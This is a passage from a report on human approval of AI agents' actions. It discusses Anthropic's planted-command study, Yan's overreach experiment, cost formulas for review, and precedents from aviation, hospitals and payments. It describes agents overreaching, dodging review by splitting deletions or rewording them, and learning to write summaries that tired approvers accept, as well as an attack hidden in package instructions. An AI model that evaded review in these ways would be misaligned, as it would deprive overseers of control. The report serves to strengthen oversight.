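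A signature on the record proves that a particular server confirmed it, not that the approver read the card. If either the company or the vendor runs that server, the other may doubt the record. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could run the server, though they acknowledge that this may be controversial.

A detailed record can expose private information. The text on the card may mention suppliers' bank details, and if the credential includes that text, every server that receives the credential may log them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend operation identifiers over natural-language descriptions that may contain personal data. But an identifier alone wouldn't show what the approver read. The company could keep the full text in its own restricted log and put only a reference in the credential. It would still have to decide how long to keep the text, since the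 auditor may ask questions years later and privacy law may require the company to delete personal data sooner.

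## How reliably people catch bad requests, and which requests to send them

A signed record shows that someone approved a request, but not whether they would have noticed a bad one. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of whether approvers notice bad requests, when it announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. The test used single commands, so applying its results to delegated tasks is an inference.

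### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

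The testers refused the dangerous command in 13.6% of sessions. Anthropic's automated check, the approver model described earlier, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed flat as sessions went on.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

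| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The difference is probably too large to be chance, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone.

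Approvers at work might do better than the testers did. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. An employee whose own records are at risk might look harder. But the testers were professionals who knew that someone was watching, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also sells the product, and a poor result for human review supports its decision to remove the prompts. Its article doesn't report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands during the study. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much of the check's advantage comes from better judgement and how much from blocking more commands overall. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could be because the testers who got through 50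 prompts were more often people who click quickly.

On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work. But he notes that 11% of the commands still got past the automated check, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's other security results. He also describes an attack that he doubts any such check could stop. An agent follows a software package's instructions to download some model files before running the tests, and the download program steals data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, so neither a person nor a model could recognise the danger from its text. Willison prefers to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

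Anthropic's evidence from real work is consistent with its experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The flagged sessions also can't show how common harm is in all sessions.

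The 13.6% figure could be too high or too low for delegated tasks. The invoice request would be harder to catch than the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous, because it looks like routine housekeeping until someone compares 41,000 files with 12,400. But an approver receives far fewer whole tasks than commands and can spend longer on each.

### What approval rates from ordinary use can show

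Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, although it also says that most of the requests are probably safe. The approval rate alone doesn't show how well people catch bad requests. If 3% of requests were bad, a reviewer who caught every bad one would approve 97% of all requests, but so would someone who refused 3% at random and missed nearly all the bad ones.

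How often people avoid prompts is better evidence that they find prompts tiresome. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. When these settings stop a prompt from appearing, the approver has no chance to catch a bad request.

Users rejected 39% of plans, so they were presumably reading at least some of them. This suggests that people pay more attention when they judge a whole task. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when the user isn't in the middle of something else, and it covers a subject the user has an opinion about.

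But people may reject a harmless plan only because they want the work done differently. Rejecting a plan also takes little effort, since the agent writes another. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the plans were dangerous or whether users rejected the dangerous ones. To test whether people catch dangerous plans, researchers could repeat the tester study with one harmful step planted in a plan.

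### Why rules written in advance protected less

A company could also reduce the number of prompts by having people decide in advance what agents may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

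One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first set four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Result | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
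|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules let through the most overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who were asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule writers and the group with the model was smaller, and was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

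Most of the rules left the decision to the participants when an action came up. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, which brought the number of overreaching actions that ran to 148.

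Some of the "ask" rules were sensible, because a "never" rule on spending would also have blocked the ride to the airport. But every action that read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of them without blocking any legitimate action. Participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

It is less clear why they then approved so much. People who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, so the prompts went mainly to people who were more permissive to begin with. This can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the actions that the "never" rules blocked, 60% of the overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Perhaps participants felt they had already set the limits, so whatever reached them must be acceptable, but Yan's experiment can't test this. Some people also changed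 their minds. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve an action that they had said before the simulation the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

Overreach in this study wasn't always harmful. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which almost everybody approved. Excluding that call, participants approved 61% of the prompted overreach in the group with rules and 32% in the group that approved every action, so the gap between the groups remains. The session took about 11 minutes and didn't involve anyone's real money or messages.

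A company's rule for deletions has the same weakness if it reads "ask a person before deleting business records", because it leaves the decision to an approver who may be busy when the request arrives. The rule "never delete originals until someone has compared the copies and confirmed a backup" settles most of the decision in advance, and the gate can enforce it. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send back to them, and using repeated decisions to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

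People in Yan's first group caught 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers did. In the four-screen study described earlier, people with the conventional prompt caught 45% of unsafe requests. One possible reason these rates are higher than Anthropic's is that bad requests were much more common in these two experiments (7 of 18 and 6 of 12), while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. But an approver at work will rarely see a bad request, so Anthropic's lower figure is probably safer to plan with.

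### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Anthropic measured a decline within one session, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that there is also a slower one. To judge what an agent proposes to do, a person needs attention, knowledge of the work, and a sense of what the agent has been doing. People keep these abilities through practice, so as agents take over the work, people gradually become worse at judging it. The paper describes this as "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves human operators least prepared for the rare failures in which they matter most.

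Mitchell and colleagues also describe how agents could make this worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents, and a tired approver is more likely to accept a confident summary that is easy to skim. If training counts that approval as a success, later agents will write more summaries like it and their approvers will examine them even less, without anyone having to intend this. The same pressure could shape how a finance agent words its requests to other agents, although Mitchell and colleagues present the loop only as a possibility and don't measure it.

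Their paper reviews existing work and makes an argument, but reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from related activities, including brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model, developers' own accounts of tedious reviewing, and the interview study of 17 developers described earlier, which Passi co-wrote. None of this evidence follows approvers over months. The distinction between tiredness and lost skill matters because a break may cure tiredness but won't restore skill. For example, a lunch break won't help an accountant who no longer handles invoices remember which ones the company has to keep.

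Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize an action that is about to happen. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply is stronger, because faster progress could make bad requests less common as well as making oversight harder. To the objection that better tools will solve the problem, they reply that tools are necessary but that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift.

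A common proposal is to let automated checks handle routine requests and have people review the consequential ones. Mitchell and colleagues largely accept this, since their remedies include automated checks and clear limits within which an agent needs no approval. AWS similarly recommends first removing requests that break policy automatically, so that people review only the ambiguous ones.

This would reduce the number of prompts, but Yan's results suggest that it wouldn't by itself help people catch more bad requests. The model in the second group sent participants all seven overreaching actions and only three of the 11 required ones. That sorting was nearly as good as it could be, yet participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. The day was too short for participants to get very tired, so sorting might help more over a full working day.

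Ambiguous requests also differ from consequential ones. A request is ambiguous if the software can't classify it, and Anthropic's testers did especially badly on commands that the software had wrongly allowed. A consequential request would cause serious damage if it went wrong, however confident the software is. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes consequential changes to live systems.

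If people see only consequential requests, they will get less practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, therefore recommends leaving some decisions to people even when software could make them. Mitchell and colleagues go further and propose that approvers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The approver of the invoice request, for example, could archive a batch by hand once a month.

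### Which tasks to send to a person

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible tasks. It lists five features that mean a person should review a task. The examples and the last column below are this report's interpretation of how those features apply to requests between agents.

| Feature | Example | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
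| Irreversible | Permanently deleting the original invoices | A fixed rule about the operation |
| High impact | Changing the bank details of every supplier | A count of the records, and the company's own estimate of the loss |
| External | Sending the archive to an outside auditor | The recipient's address |
| Novel | The storage agent's first request to delete anything | The gate's log of earlier requests |
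| Low confidence | A list of invoices that could mean two different years | Partly the wording; the agent's own estimate is unreliable |

The company, not the delegating agent, has to apply these tests. Otherwise, the finance agent could avoid review by describing a deletion as "tidying up". AWS recommends writing the categories into rules that a gateway enforces before an agent can act.

An agent could also escape review by dividing its work, even without meaning to. If the company sends every deletion of more than 1,000 files to a person, 124 requests to delete 100 invoices each would all go through without review. The gate should add up an agent's requests over a day or a week and apply the limit to the total.

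None of the five features works well alone. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible, but if a company sent every such deletion to a person, approvers would soon approve them without thinking. Mislabeling 12,400 invoices affects many records, but software can reverse it in a minute. The company has to consider reversibility and impact together, which it can do by estimating how much money a bad approval would cost after any recovery.

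### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself if the harm it prevents is worth more than the approver's time and the good work it stops by mistake. As a formula:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *w*

Here *p* is the probability that the request is harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests that the approver catches, and *L* is the loss if a harmful one goes ahead. The cost of the review is *r*, and *w* is the average value lost per request because approvers refuse some legitimate ones.

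Suppose 1 request in 200 is harmful and would cost $20,000. Without review, the expected loss is $100 per request. A 40-second review costs $1 at $90 an hour. Approvers also wrongly refuse about 6% of requests, at $100 each, which adds an average of $6 per request. The review therefore has to prevent more than $7 of expected loss per request. These amounts are all invented, but the catch rates in the table, except the break-even value, come from Anthropic's testers.

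| Catch rate | Loss prevented per request | Net value of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | $17.00 | $10.00 |
| 13.6% (average) | $13.60 | $6.60 |
| 7% (break-even) | $7.00 | $0 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $5.00 | −$2.00 |

At the average catch rate, reviewing these requests is worthwhile, even though the approver misses more than six in seven of the harmful ones. After the approver has read 50 prompts, reviewing the same requests is no longer worthwhile, because the approver catches fewer of the harmful ones.

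The formula can also set a threshold for sending requests to a person. With the other values unchanged, review at a 13.6% catch rate is worth its cost if a harmful request would cost more than about $10,300. At a 5% catch rate, the threshold is $28,000. Deleting the invoices might well cost more than either amount if the company had to reconstruct its tax records, but adding labels to files almost certainly wouldn't.

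Each unnecessary request also takes a little attention away from the necessary ones, which the formula doesn't account for. If an approver reads 20 of the $20,000 requests first thing in the morning, at a 17% catch rate, the expected saving is $340. If the same 20 arrive after 50 harmless ones and the rate has fallen to 5%, the expected saving is $100. This comparison assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline that Anthropic observed.

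Human review prevents less loss if an automated check goes first. If the check stops 89% of harmful requests, the harmful ones it misses make up about 0.055% of all requests, and the expected loss falls from $100 to $11 per request. A person who then reviewed everything the check allowed, and caught 13.6% of the remaining harmful requests, would prevent about $1.50 of loss per request at a cost of $7. That would be worthwhile only if a harmful request could cost more than about $94,000. If people catch only 5% of what the check misses, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about $250,000. Permanent deletions of important records and large payments could still justify human review, but few other tasks would.

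Letting a person overrule the check is much more dangerous. In the earlier example of an automated checker, about 8 in 100 warnings were true. Suppose the gate blocks every flagged task unless the approver releases it. Releasing all 92 harmless tasks would recover $9,200, at $100 each. But people in Yan's study approved 46% of the overreach that the model had sent them. If the approver released the eight harmful tasks at that rate, the expected loss would be about $74,000. People might do better than in Yan's study if the card showed them exactly what the checker had found, but to break even they would have to refuse about 94% of the harmful tasks.

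Anthropic's check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. Similarly, when a delegated task is blocked, a company could require a narrower request instead of offering a button to release the original.

The formula leaves out several things. A company may be unable to recover from one very large loss, so the average understates how much it would pay to avoid it. An approver's questions may improve a request that wasn't harmful, and a delegating agent's developers may learn from refusals. Delays also do harm, which grows quickly when the queue is long.

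### Limiting the load and testing the approver

A review's value depends heavily on the catch rate, so a company needs to measure that rate and keep it from falling. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping the number of reviews each person does in a given period, with a separate cap for each level of risk. For example, a company might allow each reviewer 40 minor requests an hour but only six permanent deletions. If more arrive, the company can slow or pause agents or bring in more reviewers.

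The framework doesn't include a number, and we can't take one for delegated tasks from Anthropic's study, because 50 command prompts may take a few minutes to click through, while 50 careful task reviews could take most of a day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks and moving people between kinds of work, but Anthropic didn't test whether a break would restore the catch rate to 17%.

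A company can measure how reliably approvers catch bad requests by planting requests it knows to be bad among the real ones. For example, the gate could show the approver a copy of last month's archiving request with access to twice as many files. The gate has to keep planted requests from running, even if the approver accepts them. Anthropic did this by changing only the text on the screen. For a delegated task, the gate would not send the request to the receiving agent.

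*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying near misses from the company's own history. Reviewers with plenty of time first establish the right answer, and the company then measures how often approvers reach it under their normal workload. This shows how much of the problem comes from the workload. If approvers miss the same requests even when they aren't rushed, shorter shifts won't help, and the approvers may need better information or more knowledge of the task.

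A few planted requests can't measure one approver's performance accurately. If an approver catches 3 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%, so their reviews could be losing money or well worth having. If they catch 14 of 100, the range narrows to about 9% to 22%, all above the 7% break-even rate. But if one request in 50 is planted, an approver has to review 5,000 requests to see 100 planted ones, which takes more than two working weeks at 60 an hour. It usually makes more sense to combine several approvers' results and judge the review arrangement rather than each individual.

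The planted requests must also resemble real bad ones. A request to "delete all company data" would inflate everyone's score because it is so easy to spot. It helps to include the less obvious problems described in earlier sections, such as a dropped restriction or an extra folder. The tests may also make approvers more alert, because they would see bad requests more often.

Between tests, a company can watch for indirect signs of careless review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and whether people stop asking for more information when more is at stake. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever the company measures. For example, an approver who knows that quick decisions look bad can leave a request open for 30 seconds without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend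 responding to missed test cases with a break, a change of work or retraining. If approvers feared losing their jobs over missed cases, they would have a reason to refuse anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate but also lead to more wrong refusals.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. An agent that archives invoices probably isn't one, while an agent that screens job applicants probably is. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

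- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for police, migration and border authorities. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum catch rate or a maximum workload.

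The duty concerning automation bias is unusual because it requires a provider to influence what people are aware of. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, says the duty is hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the invoice example, the company that uses the agents sets the approver's workload, and the vendor may never learn that the approver sees 60 requests an hour. Awareness alone may also achieve little. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands, although nobody had warned them about this particular risk.

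Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, now in force, delayed its start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

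The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, so companies don't yet have an official benchmark for deciding whether an approver who catches one bad request in seven provides effective oversight.

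## Approval in aviation, hospitals, payments and software deployment

Pilots, pharmacists, bank staff and software engineers approved requests on screens long before AI agents began making them. The designers of those systems had to decide who proposes the work, what the approver sees, how receiving a request differs from approving it, and what happens if nobody answers. In some of these systems, researchers have also measured how often approvers catch mistakes. None of the systems involves one AI agent delegating to another, so applying their lessons to delegated tasks is an inference.

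### Aviation: receiving an instruction and agreeing to it

With controller-pilot data link, an air traffic controller sends instructions to the cockpit as text instead of by voice. The controller might propose a climb to 35,000 feet, and the crew reads the message on a display and chooses a reply. Controllers should use the method only when time isn't critical, because an answer can take several minutes, according to *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, an overview on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. The replies in the table come from *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, rules for controllers from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

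| Reply | Meaning | Does it settle an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical acknowledgement | The equipment has received a message it can display | No |
| STANDBY | The crew will answer shortly | No |
| ROGER | The crew has received the message | Not a valid reply to an instruction |
| WILCO | The crew understands the instruction and will comply | Yes |
| UNABLE | The crew can't comply | Yes |

Equipment sends the logical acknowledgement, so it commits nobody to anything. Crews use ROGER, which means "received", only to answer information, such as a notice that radar service has ended. They can't use it to answer an instruction to climb, which prevents the confusion that "accepted" causes between agents. The comparison with an approver isn't exact, because the pilots who agree to a climb also carry it out.

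An instruction does not authorize any action until it is answered. If a message times out, the controller and crew go back to voice, according to SKYbrary's overview. Under the FAA rules, a controller replacing an open instruction must issue the new one by voice and hear the pilot acknowledge it before cancelling the old one.

The cockpit may have a timer too. A European Patent Office patent text describes one that marks an unanswered message "EXPIRED", after which the crew has to find it in a log before replying. Crews sometimes send STANDBY just to get more time. An approver could ask a question for the same purpose, which is another reason to keep the review's time limit running while waiting for the answer.

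An old instruction can also look new. Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3* describes a case from September 2017 in which a climb instruction failed to reach one flight but arrived during the next, and that crew climbed 1,000 feet. According to FlightGlobal, the international pilots' federation warned that crews could not see when a controller had sent a message.

The remedy was a limit on message delay. *Latency Monitor Implementation in NZZO FIR*, a paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes a limit of 300 seconds. Boeing-type equipment still displays a message that exceeds the limit, but adds a warning. Airbus-type equipment hides the message from the crew and prompts the sender to try again or call by voice. Some aircraft have no such timer, according to Code7700, a pilot's website. For a request to delete files, hiding a late message seems the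 better design, since a busy approver could miss a warning. The gate would also have to measure a request's age from when the delegating agent sent it, because if the clock started on arrival, the old climb instruction would have counted as new.

Data link also allows only one reply to a message with several instructions, so a crew that can follow only three of four has to refuse them all. SKYbrary advises avoiding such messages unless the instructions have to go together. By that rule, the finance agent should have sent the copying and the deletion separately.

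Crews who reply WILCO ("will comply") to an instruction don't always carry it out correctly. In January 2026, the FAA's *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks* warned airlines about crews over the North Atlantic who agreed to a new route and then loaded it late or wrongly. Controllers in Gander, Canada, ask crews to confirm their route about five minutes after WILCO, but some crews confirmed before they had finished loading it. If a company asks its storage agent whether it has copied the invoices, the agent could likewise say yes before it has finished, so the company should check the file store instead.

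### What happened when pilots had to consent to automation

The aviation research closest to reviewing an agent's request is on "management by consent", in which automation proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to each fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each of the eight descents contained a different conflict, so the pilots had 240 chances in total to catch one.

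*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break another flight restriction or tell the crew to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unexpected way. The researchers also varied time pressure, whether the display used text or graphics, and how the clearance got into the aircraft's computers.

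Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. One explanation, from *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), is that pilots of highly automated aircraft check the instruments they expect to change, so they can miss changes elsewhere. In some flight computers, for example, choosing a different runway also deletes the altitude restrictions for the approach, and pilots often don't notice because they have no reason to look.

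This is the most useful aviation result for reviewing delegated tasks. An approver who expects invoices to move to an archive will look for invoices in an archive, and that check won't reveal the 28,600 other files. If approvers are like these pilots, few will look for extra effects, so a review card has to list them.

Pilots were less likely to notice an impossible instruction to descend when the clearance loaded automatically into the aircraft's computers, and they knew less about their current altitude. After the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them tried to fix the autopilot even though it was working. Typing in a clearance is tedious, but it makes the pilot read the numbers. A company might get some of the same benefit by having approvers enter the number of files they expect an agent to delete, though nobody has tested this for delegated tasks.

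People can also miss an error that is on the screen in front of them. Olson cites a simulator experiment in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page containing an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control, but also if they had low trust in the automation. It is easy to see why someone would check a trusted sender less carefully, but the second result is harder to explain. It suggests that telling approvers to distrust agents won't necessarily make them better at catching mistakes.

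Every descent in the experiment contained a conflict, so the experiment can't show how often pilots would have refused a good clearance. Encountering a conflict every time may also have made the pilots more alert than they would be on an ordinary flight. If so, they would perform worse in practice.

A second pilot can help only by reading the message separately. Cardosi and Lennertz (2017), in *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route*, recommend that both pilots read each clearance silently and then compare what they understood. If one reads it aloud, the other tends to see what they just heard. Two people approving a large deletion should therefore record their answers before they talk, and the second shouldn't see the first's decision.

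Asking for consent also interrupts people. *Flight Crew cooperation during Controller-Pilot Datalink Communication Trials*, which draws on 11 months of observed airline flights, found that data-link messages easily took precedence over other cockpit work. An approval card may likewise disrupt an approver's other duties as well as take time to read.

Automation can instead act unless someone vetoes it. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment in which people supervised drones, compared this arrangement and one requiring consent with others that left more of the work to the person. Participants performed better, with less stress and workload, under the consent and veto arrangements. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent, and one participant disliked drones making choices before anyone had confirmed them. This evidence is weak, but it gives little support to the idea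 that people find it easier to watch for actions to veto than to respond to requests for consent.

### Hospitals: a trained checker and too many alerts

In a hospital, a doctor enters an electronic order for a drug. A pharmacist sees the drug, dose and route alongside the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results, and has to verify the order before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. Software adds alerts, for example when two drugs interact.

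Health software has separate states for receiving an order and agreeing to fulfil it. The standards body HL7 publishes FHIR, a format for exchanging health records in which a "Task" tracks a piece of requested work. In HL7's *Task Status*, "received" means a potential performer has claimed the task but is still deciding whether to do it. "Accepted" means the performer has agreed but hasn't started. HL7's *Clinical Order Workflows* uses "received" when a performer needs more information, and records the reason in a second field. The sender can then see that its request is waiting for an answer and isn't stuck. A2A's "submitted" state doesn't show this.

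Not everybody uses the extra "received" state. A Swiss guide, CH UMZH Connect's *Workflow States*, deliberately omits it and lets a task go directly from "requested" to "accepted" or "in progress". Even an example from HL7, in which a laboratory performs a blood test, goes from "requested" to "accepted". This is harmless if the laboratory decides quickly, but it would matter more for a request that waits three hours for an approver.

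FHIR's "accepted" has the same limitation as FIPA's "agree", because it records only that the performer is willing to do the work. A laboratory can accept a blood test that no doctor should have ordered. For a drug, a pharmacist checks the order itself, but a FHIR task has no state to record that check.

A pharmacist normally reviews an order before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. US hospital accreditation rules make exceptions, including for emergencies in which waiting would harm the patient. Many wards have a locked drug cabinet with an override for such emergencies. In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee used the override to look for the sedative Versed by typing its first two letters. She took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, without a pharmacist's review, and the patient died. Any emergency route around an approver needs its own limits,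 such as a short list of what it can release.

In 2006, Jennifer Cina and colleagues observed a hospital pharmacy in which technicians filled 140,755 doses. About 3.6% contained an error, and pharmacists caught 79% of those errors during their routine check. The study is a good measure of how well pharmacists check filled doses, but it did not cover checks of the original orders.

That is far better than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, but training is only one possible reason. Errors were common, at about one dose in 28, so the pharmacists had regular practice at finding them. They could also compare each dose with the order, whereas the testers had to work out for themselves what a command would do. An approver who can compare a requested list of files with the list the accounts manager attached is in a position more like the pharmacists', and might also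 do better.

In a 2015 study at one medical centre, Christy Gorbach and colleagues found that errors were more common when pharmacists verified more orders per shift. They found 92 reported errors among about 1.9 million verified orders. That count includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and reported, so it is a poor measure of how many errors pharmacists missed.

Alerts have a much poorer record. A 2020 review of 23 studies by Tahmina Nasrin Poly and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug alerts on average. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides to be appropriate. The range is wide partly because the kinds of alert differed. In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 73% of alerts and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. By those figures, clinicians wrongly overrode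 roughly 29 of every 100 alerts.

An override rate by itself is therefore as ambiguous as an approval rate. The hospital researchers learned more by having experts judge a sample of the overrides, and a company could do the same with a sample of its past approvals.

### Payments: a code that works for one amount and one payee

European payment law has a clear rule about what an approval covers. When someone pays online, the bank usually requires strong authentication, such as a fingerprint in the bank's app. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, also requires "dynamic linking", which means the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee and generate an authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

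Suppose a buyer approves a €900 payment to a furniture shop, and malicious software on the buyer's computer changes the payee to a thief's account. The code fails because it belongs to a different payment, so the bank doesn't have to detect the software or judge whether the new payee looks suspicious. The same article requires the bank to protect the information it displays. Otherwise, the screen could show the shop's name while the buyer approved a payment to the thief, and the code would work.

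For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this would allow some changes within the batch. If a company approves €9,000 for one supplier and €1,000 for another, swapping the amounts changes neither the total nor the payees. Banks also have to protect the integrity of the payment details by other means, so an attacker may not be able to exploit this. But for the same reason, an approval to delete "12,400 files" should include a fingerprint of the list, since a different list could have the same number of entries.

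Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is unauthorised unless the payer has consented to it, and silence doesn't count as consent. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to tell the payer, before a transfer, whether the payee's name matches the account number. The payer can go ahead despite a mismatch. Like the file store's count on a review card, the result of the check comes from a record that the person asking for the money doesn't control.

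In ISO 20022, an international format for payment messages, the status "RCVD" means that the bank has received a payment request, and "ACTC" means that the request has passed authentication and technical checks. "PATC" means that only some of the people who must authorise the payment have done so. A2A has no status like PATC. The full name of ACTC begins with "Accepted", as do the names of several later statuses, including the one for a completed payment. A programmer who checks only for that word could treat a request that has passed its technical checks as a completed payment.

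In companies, one employee often enters a payment and another releases it, roles that banks call "maker" and "checker". The software holds the payment until the checker acts and prevents the maker from releasing it. If two checkers each missed 21% of errors, as the hospital pharmacists did, and their misses were independent, about 4% of errors would get past both.

Independence among approvers is hard to achieve. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the transaction. According to a US court ruling from February 2021, all three believed that one software setting was enough to keep the principal inside the bank, when three were required. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but didn't give the amount. The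 warning looked correct because the interest payment was supposed to leave the bank.

A sentence such as "$894 million will leave the bank" would probably have stopped the payment. The case also shows that adding approvers doesn't help much when they all share a misunderstanding. A second approver for the invoices might be more useful if they knew the record-keeping rules or ran the backups than if they did the same job as the first.

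Two roles also offer little protection if one intruder controls both. In February 2016, thieves sent fraudulent orders from Bangladesh Bank's account over SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment messages, and stole $81 million. SWIFT later warned its members that attackers in such cases had stolen the credentials of staff who could create and approve messages. An agent that can operate both the finance agent's account and the approver's email could likewise create and approve a payment on its own.

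Dynamic linking can't protect a payer who approves the exact amount and payee but is wrong about who the payee is or why they want the money. UK Finance, a banking trade body, reported that criminals tricked people in Britain into sending £450.7 million this way in 2024. Similarly, an exact list of invoices would protect the approver against a later change to the list, but not if the accounts manager had never wanted the originals deleted.

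### Software deployment: reviewing a plan and running that plan

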